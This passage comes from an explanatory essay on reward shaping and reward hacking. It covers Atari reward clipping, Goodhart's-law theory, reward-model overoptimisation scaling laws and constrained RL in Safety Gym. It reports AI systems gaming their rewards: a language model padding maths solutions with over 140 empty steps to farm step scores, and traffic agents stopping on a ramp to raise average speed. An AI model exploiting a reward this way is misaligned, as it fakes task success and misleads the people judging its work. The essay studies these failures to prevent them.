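We also learn little from a high score about how the humanoid moved. Mania and colleagues repeated the training many times, changing only the random numbers, and found humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved along in a swirling motion.

### A ghost for the price of a pellet

Designers can distort a reward without adding a bonus. DeepMind's DQN system learned to play a wide range of Atari games with one set of training settings. This was difficult because the games award very different numbers of points. In Pong, a reward is never larger than 1, while eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger changes to the network, so a setting that suits one game can ruin learning in another. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

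Clipping fits the return identity if we define the shaping term as the difference it makes:

F = clip(R) − R

Clipping adds an F of −1,599 to the reward for a ghost worth 1,600 points and −24 to the reward for a pellet worth 25, so both earn 1. The agent therefore learns to score as often as possible, regardless of how many points it gets each time. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses clipping as an example of a wider practice, in which researchers train agents on one objective because it is easier to learn from and evaluate them on another.

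To see what clipping did to play, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, ran three versions of an improved DQN on 57 games. One had clipped rewards, and another had the original rewards with no other change. The third had the original rewards and a method called Pop-Art, which keeps adjusting the scale of the values the network has to learn. The researchers then compared the real game scores of the Pop-Art version with published scores for the clipped version. Here are four of the games, with the scores of a human tester for comparison:

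| Game | Clipped | Unclipped, with Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the agent trained on unclipped rewards with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts. We would expect this difference, because only the unclipped rewards reflect how much more a ghost is worth than a pellet.

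The result in Time Pilot is more surprising, because the clipped agent earned more points in the long run. The unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. Van Hasselt et al. attribute the result partly to discounting. With γ = 0.99, both agents took account of rewards only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the unclipped agent went for the large reward nearby even though this lowered its later score. The distorted reward helped in this game much as the exploration bonus helped Singh et al.'s foraging agent.

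The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4% in its favour, but large gains on a few games raised the mean difference to 34%.

Since these two versions differed in two ways, some of the changes may be due to Pop-Art. The natural comparison would have been a version with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, but the paper reports no game scores for it. It does report that no single step size suited that version, because the updates were far too small on some games or far too large on others. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) separates the two effects better. It reports on a single agent that learned all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110% of human performance when rewards were clipped and 101% when they were not. Without clipping or Pop-Art, its median was close to 0%.

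On a typical Atari game, clipping did no harm and may have helped a little. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because many Atari games are designed so that a player who collects many rewards of any size does well. Designers can't count on that in other tasks. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several later large-scale agents trained on unclipped rewards and instead compressed the values they learned, so that large rewards still counted for more than small ones.

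### A solution with more than 140 steps

A large language model can also be the agent in reinforcement learning. Its actions are the text it writes. For a maths problem, a program can reward the model if its final answer is correct. This reward is sparse, so researchers have tried rewarding the intermediate reasoning steps too. These step rewards often come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step is correct.

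In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for both correct answers and individual steps on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1.

The model began to write more and more steps. In one example, the problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The model wrote steps with no mathematics in them, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", and the process reward model scored each above 0.9. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but each still added to the total. The solution's return was 146.42. Since no step can earn more than 1, the model must have written at least 147 steps.

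Gao and colleagues confirmed the fault without any training. They padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle. The padded solutions earned far higher returns than the originals.

Accuracy on the test problems showed what the padding had cost. The table gives the share of problems solved when the model always picks its most likely next piece of text:

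| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Answers and step scores, after the first of five rounds | 11.16% |
| Answers and normalised step scores, after two rounds | 29.66% |
| Answers and normalised step scores, after five rounds | 12.36% |
| Answers and step scores, with both repairs | 31.44% |

After one round of training with step scores, the model solved fewer than half as many problems as before. Normalising the scores, which puts them on a standard scale, only delayed the collapse.

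The first of the two repairs, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets anything above zero to zero. A good step then earns nothing and a poor one earns a penalty, so extra steps cannot raise the return. The second, Delta, gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The last step earns no step reward, and the one before it keeps its full score.

Suppose one solution has 5 good steps, each with a score of 0.9, and reaches the correct answer. Another has the same 5 steps followed by 100 filler steps with a score of 0.15 each, and its answer is wrong. With a Clip threshold of 0.5, their returns are:

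| | Plain step scores | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 9.5 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Padded and wrong | 19.5 | −35 | 0.9 |

With plain step scores, the wrong solution earns twice as much as the correct one. Either repair puts the correct solution ahead.

Delta's step rewards form a telescoping sum, as in potential-based shaping, and add up to the score of the first step. This doesn't quite give policy invariance, because a language model writes its own first step, whereas the sum in potential-based shaping depends on a starting state the agent can't choose. Similarly, when the training algorithm evaluates a later step, it counts that step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The model can therefore still gain from a step that the process reward model overrates. But its total from step scores can't exceed 1, however many steps it writes, and a correct answer earns a reward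 of 5.

The repairs stopped the collapse, but step scores still improved the results very little. With both repairs, the model solved 31.44% of the problems, less than one percentage point more than with a reward for correct answers only. Gao and colleagues found similarly modest gains on most of the other models they tested, none of which had more than 7 billion parameters.

These experiments are two years old, and language models have changed a great deal since. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes step rewards that failed to help models learn, which is a different problem from reward hacking. It divided solutions into steps at sentence endings, line breaks or special tags, and tried scoring the steps with a language model as judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with heuristics based on the model's uncertainty. None of these designs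 gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Rewards that looked plausible were also specific to one kind of task, so a design for linear algebra didn't carry over to logical inference. These failures give designers a second reason to doubt that step rewards are worth the trouble.

Models can also earn bonuses for format and tool use without solving the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 5 points and the model gets 1 more for putting its answer between the right tags. It can collect this bonus only once per problem, so a formatted wrong answer still earns less than a correct one. But the average return can rise by a full point while accuracy stays the same. A bonus of 0.1 for each use of a calculator is riskier if uses are unlimited, because 51 pointless calculations earn more than a correct answer.

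### Which cases are good evidence?

To show that an agent earned reward at the expense of the task, we need to know both its reward and how well it did the task. Gao and colleagues come closest to providing both. They report accuracy before training, after training with step scores, and after training without them, and the padding test shows that the reward itself was at fault. The return of 146.42 comes from a single solution, but the rising number of steps during training fits the same explanation.

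The Atari experiments also provide good evidence on a slightly different question, which is how two training rewards affected the real game score. A designer needs that comparison, but the results don't include the clipped returns alongside the game scores. The results for individual games also don't show how much of each change was due to Pop-Art.

The CoastRunners post compares the agent's score with those of human players, but it describes the agent's racing without measuring it. The humanoid's 5,000 points for standing still can be calculated from the reward function, but Mania and colleagues don't say how often their agents ended up standing still or how far the successful ones walked. The flipped brick is a believable anecdote from the people who built the system, but they report no return or success rate for it.

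*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested this more systematically in a set of small environments. In some of them, the reward that the agent sees differs from a separate performance function that measures what the designers wanted. Two standard learning agents became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the performance function. The paper calls this result expected, since neither agent had a mechanism for dealing with the difference. The designers also created the conflict on purpose, so the result can't show how often such conflicts arise by accident. The other cases can't show this either, because researchers are much more likely to write about a reward function that failed than about one that worked.

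## Why can more optimisation widen the gap?

One of the language models trained on step scores got better at maths before it got worse. The reward function stayed the same throughout, so further optimisation caused the decline.

Researchers have studied this pattern with probability theory, geometry and controlled experiments. They usually compare a proxy reward, which they use to train the agent, with a true reward, which they use to judge the agent. If the proxy is a shaped reward, the true reward is the task reward.

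### Selecting for error

Suppose a designer wants the best of many policies but sees only a proxy score for each, which equals the policy's true return plus an error. The policy with the highest score will probably have an above-average true return, but it will probably also have an above-average error, because a large positive error helps a policy get the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. (They are not the group behind the step-score experiments, whose first author is also called Gao.) Let the true return X and the error Z be independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Policies with a proxy score of c then have an average true return of

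c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, the true return is on average half the score. A designer who moves from a policy that scores 2 to one that scores 6 can expect a true return of 3 instead of 1. The gap between score and true return also grows from 1 to 3, but the extra selection is still worthwhile.

The score predicts true return less well among the top-scoring policies. When true return and error each have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and true return is 0.71 across all policies but only 0.32 among the top 2.3% by score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case because true return keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation approaches zero. They prove that the same happens when true return and error are normally distributed and correlated, provided true return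 varies more than the error.

Errors are more dangerous when their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, the highest scores mostly belong to ordinary policies with enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error.

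Their analysis assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and construct a strong case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. In one version, raising the required score tenfold cuts the average value of the goal about a hundredfold. They built this example to show what can happen, and call for empirical work on which real measures have heavy-tailed errors.

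### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Selection on noise is one of four mechanisms in a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise this classification.

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so a high score partly reflects noise, as when a basketball coach picks players on height alone.
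- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the agent into a range where proxy and goal no longer go together, as when longer answers are better up to a point and a language model goes far beyond it.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together for some other reason, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when informative answers happen to be long and a model pads an uninformative one.
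- In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims deliberately games the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because cases in the ordinary range don't show that the relationship between proxy and objective will change.

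The formula above also helps distinguish the mechanisms. If the error is independent and normally distributed, the true return rises whenever the score does. So if the true return rises and then falls while the score keeps rising, there must be another cause, such as an extremal effect or an error with a heavier tail.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a proxy would have to be like for an increase in its return never to reduce the true return. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

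J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ, but it can't reverse their order.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This pair of rewards is unhackable, because no choice of rooms gets more proxy reward than another choice while leaving fewer rooms clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic gets more proxy reward than one that cleans the other two rooms.

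The first pair is safe only because the robot must make definite choices. If it can act at random, one policy could clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, while another could clean the attic 40% of the time and always clean the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 versus 0.4) but lower on the true reward (0.5 versus 1.4).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the action frequencies that Grześ used to analyse shaping. If we can adjust these frequencies by any small amount, and the two reward functions disagree about even one trade-off, some adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.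 The result still holds for only the policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. With a finite set of policies, however, unhackable pairs outside these two exceptions always exist.

Potential-based shaping falls under the first exception because it preserves the ranking of all policies. If a bonus changes the ranking, more optimisation can widen the gap, as the example of the robot that stepped back and forth shows.

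The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a pair counts as hackable if one bad comparison exists anywhere, even if no training run would ever go from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest that later work look for proxies that are safe approximately, or safe under limited optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes how strict the definition is, and applies it to only two policies, the best policy for the current proxy and a reference policy. Unhackability is achievable for such a small set, but it guarantees only that the proxy doesn't reverse the order of those two policies.

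### Sliding along a wall

Optimising a hackable proxy may still improve the true return for most of training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain when the improvement stops.

A policy's action frequencies can serve as the coordinates of a point. If the task has finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Its corners represent policies that never choose at random.

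Return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as the angle between their directions, ignoring any part of a direction along which policies cannot differ. The angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically, as a task reward and its potential-based shaped version do.

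To see how training can go wrong, suppose two numbers describe every policy, x between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. The proxy return is x + y/2 and the true return is x − y/2, so the directions in which they rise fastest are about 53° apart. Training starts at x = y = 0 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
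|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First wall | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Corner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At first the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction, and both returns rise because the angle is less than 90°. At x = 1 it meets a wall. It can still raise the proxy return by sliding along the wall towards higher y, but this lowers the true return. When it reaches the corner, the proxy return is at its maximum and the agent has lost all its gains in true return.

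In a larger task, the path can meet many walls and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that each stretch gains less proxy return per unit of distance than the last, because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. The more the path turns, the more likely the true return is to fall, though a smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes this less likely. Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly.

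The researchers measured how often the true return rises and then falls in experiments on grids, cliffs, randomly generated tasks and branching trees, the largest with 512 states. They blended random pairs of reward functions to make proxies at various angles from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Because the reward functions were random, we can't infer from this figure how often a human-designed proxy would fail.

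The geometry also gives a rule for early stopping. The designer chooses an angle θ that she believes is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. She stops training just before the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, that threshold is about 0.89. The proxy gains about 1.12 per unit on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second, so training stops at the wall, where the true return is 0.75.

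If θ is large enough, the true return never falls, whichever reward within that angle is the true one. The stopping point also gives the best worst-case result of any point on the path. In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time.

The stopping rule often ends training too soon. If the true reward in the example had been identical to the proxy, the agent would have stopped at 1.25 when it could have reached 2. In the experiments, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule also depends on a good guess of θ. With θ = 20° in the example, the threshold drops to 0.38 and the agent moves all the way to the corner. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where it is essential to avoid a fall in the true reward.

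### Larger agents on faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on a true reward. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in too few places. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

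| Environment | What the agent controls | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Some of the cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | Social distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game Riverraid | A plane | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest abrupt fall in true reward came in a task where cars merged onto a highway. The true reward penalised long commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged by slowing the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

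Keeping a car on the ramp can produce a higher average speed than letting it merge. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one car waits on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp, its passengers never arrive, but the average is about 28.6.

Pan and his co-authors later sorted trained policies for this task by their true reward. Of the 23 they could classify clearly, they judged 7 problematic. Their example of a trustworthy policy was a tiny network with one hidden layer of 4 units.

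Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. They warn that a designer who extrapolates from tests on small agents would not see them coming. Three simple detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, but each had at least one task on which it distinguished problematic policies from acceptable ones little better than chance, or worse.

These failures can occur even when the proxy was not bad from the start. In most of the cases examined, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. The only exception was the merging task, the most vivid example, where failure is least surprising because the correlation was negative.

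The glucose result depends on what we count as the true reward. The proxy measured a patient's health risk, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved, but a patient who could afford the treatment might well prefer it.

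In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the score rose too, although some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran on. When the researchers varied training time instead of network size, the true reward rose and then fell under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Whether a proxy looks safe can therefore depend on which kind of capability the test varies.

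### Training against a learned reward

Pan and his co-authors wrote their proxies by hand. Developers of language models often train a second network, the reward model, to serve as the proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

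Measuring over-optimisation here would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series, now several generations old, against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

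They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

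With d as the square root of this divergence, the average gold score followed two curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the other formula probably fails very close to the starting model.

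One question from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Here is the answer with the highest proxy score as the number of candidates grew:

| Candidates | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
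| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As the number of candidates rises from 10 to 100, the proxy score rises by 0.66 and the gold score falls by 0.82. The gold score then recovers, because scores on single questions are much noisier than averages. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, since the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. The gold score is itself a model's estimate, so a fall in it can be misleading.

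Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Pan's results might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and his co-authors compared only these two sizes.

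In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. link the two coefficients, α and β, to the four kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional effects make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. Extremal effects occur when optimisation takes the answers outside the range the reward model learned from. They are probably the main cause of the fall in the gold score, which β describes. Gao et al. didn't expect adversarial effects from models this weak, and they warn that their curves may break down for models capable of such strategies.

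Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point, hoping to keep the model where the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance but did not measurably change the gold score at that distance. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early, with the model settling sooner at a point on the same curve. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the scores at a given distance, though a developer who watched only the proxy score would have thought it had improved the trade-off. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

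Fresh comparisons should help more. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes α and β stay the same from round to round.

### What later work has changed

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so the judge was again a model. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove over-optimisation,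 and may have made it worse.

Lambert says in undated lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback that the same pattern recurs in practice. The training reward keeps rising, so the run looks healthy, but scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

The 2022 experiments left open how far to optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive two limits on the gain in true reward. The first comes from the KL budget K, the distance the policy may move from its starting point. The second comes from the number of comparisons, M. Those comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest, so at best the policy can pick the winner among the relevant answers it has information about. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction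 p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Beyond a budget of about log(pM), the data therefore provide no reliable guidance for further optimisation. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that budget is about 8, and ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3.

They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. A curve in √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in these scores. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

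The evidence for that exact form is weaker than the fit suggests. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the preference labels were noisy. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root.

Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer with only the proxy couldn't do. Their theory gives a limit on how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't predict how steeply the true reward falls after the peak. They leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

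## Does a penalty change what the agent does or only what it scores?

When a shaping term is a penalty, the designer subtracts a multiple of something she wants less of, such as collisions, energy use or long answers. The KL penalty on language models works this way. Let G be the return from the task before any penalty, C the total cost over an episode, and λ (lambda) the price of one unit of cost. The penalised score is

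S = G − λC

This is the return identity again, with H = −λC. Suppose policy P earns a return of 100 at a cost of 40, and policy Q earns 70 at a cost of 5. Their scores depend on the price:

| λ | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 67.5 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 69.5 |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, P's score rises from 60 to 96, although its behavior doesn't change. Q is ahead at λ = 1, but P overtakes it when λ falls below 6/7 (about 0.86) and is still ahead at λ = 0.5.

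Changing λ during training may also change the agent's behaviour, because the agent then learns from a different reward. An agent that had to choose between P and Q would learn Q at λ = 1 and P at λ = 0.5. A learning curve can therefore mix changes in behaviour with changes in scoring. If the designer lowers λ during training, the penalised score rises even if the agent has stopped learning.

Researchers should therefore report return and cost separately. A reader who knows that the return is 100 and the cost is 40 can calculate the score for any penalty weight, but can't recover the return and cost from a score of 60 alone.

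### Which penalties belong in the results?

Some penalties, like the one for changing lanes, are only training aids and should not count toward the final score. Bahrpeyma notes that in classical shaping, the agent is still judged on the original objective.

Other penalties measure harm or expense that people do care about, such as collisions and energy use. Leaving these out of the results would make a car that crashes look as good as one that doesn't. "Always report the unpenalised score" is therefore bad advice if it means omitting them.

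A designer can usually tell whether a penalty covers something that matters in itself or only shapes behavior by imagining two agents that do equally well at everything else. If two cars arrive at the same time with equally comfortable passengers, it doesn't matter which one changed lanes more often, but it does matter if one of them hit a cyclist.

A penalty on the same quantity, such as length, can be a training aid in one system and reflect a real cost in another. A developer might penalise length in a chatbot only because its reward model overrates long answers. But when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, every extra word adds to the computing bill.

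*Length Value Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction within training. It trains a network to predict the future penalty for continuing an answer. If the designer subtracts that penalty from the objective, the model learns to trade some accuracy for brevity. If she uses the prediction as a potential function instead, it affects only how the model learns.

### The case for one number

Somebody eventually has to choose between P and Q, and any choice implies a trade-off between return and cost, even an unwritten one. Reporting the two figures separately doesn't show which agent to choose, because P has the better return and Q the better cost. With ten figures, almost every agent would be best at something, and researchers could emphasise whichever figure favoured their own. Knox and colleagues point out that a single performance metric ranks all policies, and that a reward function for driving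 has to combine progress, collisions, fuel, passenger comfort and much else into one number anyway.

The combined score is especially useful when λ is a real price. If the return G is income in pounds, C is electricity use in kilowatt-hours, and λ is the price per kilowatt-hour, then G − λC is profit. Knox and colleagues propose designing driving rewards in units of money, which would give every weight this kind of meaning.

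However, most penalty weights aren't market prices. Passengers, pedestrians and manufacturers would give a collision different weights, but a published score applies one weight for all of them. The total also hides information an engineer needs, because a car that drives too slowly needs different repairs from one that crashes.

A researcher can pick a policy by its combined score, as long as she also publishes the return, the cost and λ. For rare disasters, she should report more than averages, because an average of one collision per episode could mean one collision in every episode or a hundred collisions in one episode out of a hundred.

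### Setting a limit instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't price the cost at all. She sets a limit d, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within it:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

With a limit of 10, Q is the better of our two policies because P isn't allowed. With a limit of 50, both are allowed and P is better.

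Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers on safe exploration should adopt this form as their standard. They object to a fixed penalty mainly because a designer can't work out before training which λ will produce the level of safety she wants. If λ is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

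OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a blog post about the same work, gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Suppose a careful car completes 4 trips an hour at $10 each, while a reckless one completes 6 and has one collision. The reckless car earns more whenever the fine is below $20. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

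Lagrangian methods automate this adjustment. They look for the policy that maximises the following expression and the λ, never negative, that minimises it:

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

The penalty weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The penalised score from such a run is nearly useless for tracking progress, because λ keeps changing.

P and Q also show why no table could convert limits into penalty weights. With a limit of 20, P goes over and Q uses only a quarter of the allowance. The best plan is to follow P in 3 episodes out of 7 and Q in the rest, which uses exactly 20 on average and returns about 82.9. No fixed penalty weight singles out this plan. Always following P scores highest when the weight is below 6/7, and always following Q does when it is above. At exactly 6/7, every mixture of the two has the same score.

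### Return and cost in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to test constrained methods. Simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered space. The benchmark counts the time steps in which a robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or knocking into a fragile vase. The experiments set the limit at 25 such steps in an episode of 1,000.

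The paper tests PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, and Lagrangian versions of both. It also tests CPO, which calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives average results over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO gets 1. Excess cost is how far the trained agent's cost went over the limit. The last two columns are our own calculations, which combine the paper's figures using two different penalty weights.

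| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Return minus excess | Return minus half the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | −0.04 | 0.53 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Halving the penalty per unit of cost moves TRPO from last place to first, so the separate figures for return and cost are much more informative than the combined score. The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% or more of PPO's excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of its return.

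Ray and colleagues avoid a combined score by ranking every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't. Among agents that meet it, one beats another only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, which matters if a robot learns in the real world and can hurt people while it learns. This rule leaves some pairs unranked, such as TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, because TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return but also a slightly higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245). *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks look only at the final policy's return and cost, so they miss harm done during training.

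The results for Doggo, a four-legged robot, show why a safety figure alone isn't enough. PPO-Lagrangian cut Doggo's excess cost to 2.1% of PPO's, but its return, also measured relative to PPO's, was 0.0. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and do the tasks, so the robot was capable of them.

Even the return in Safety Gym is partly shaped, because the benchmark's rewards include bonuses for getting closer to the goal. A count of goals reached would be a cleaner measure. Each result also comes from only three training runs per environment, with hand-tuned settings, so the small differences between algorithms are unreliable.

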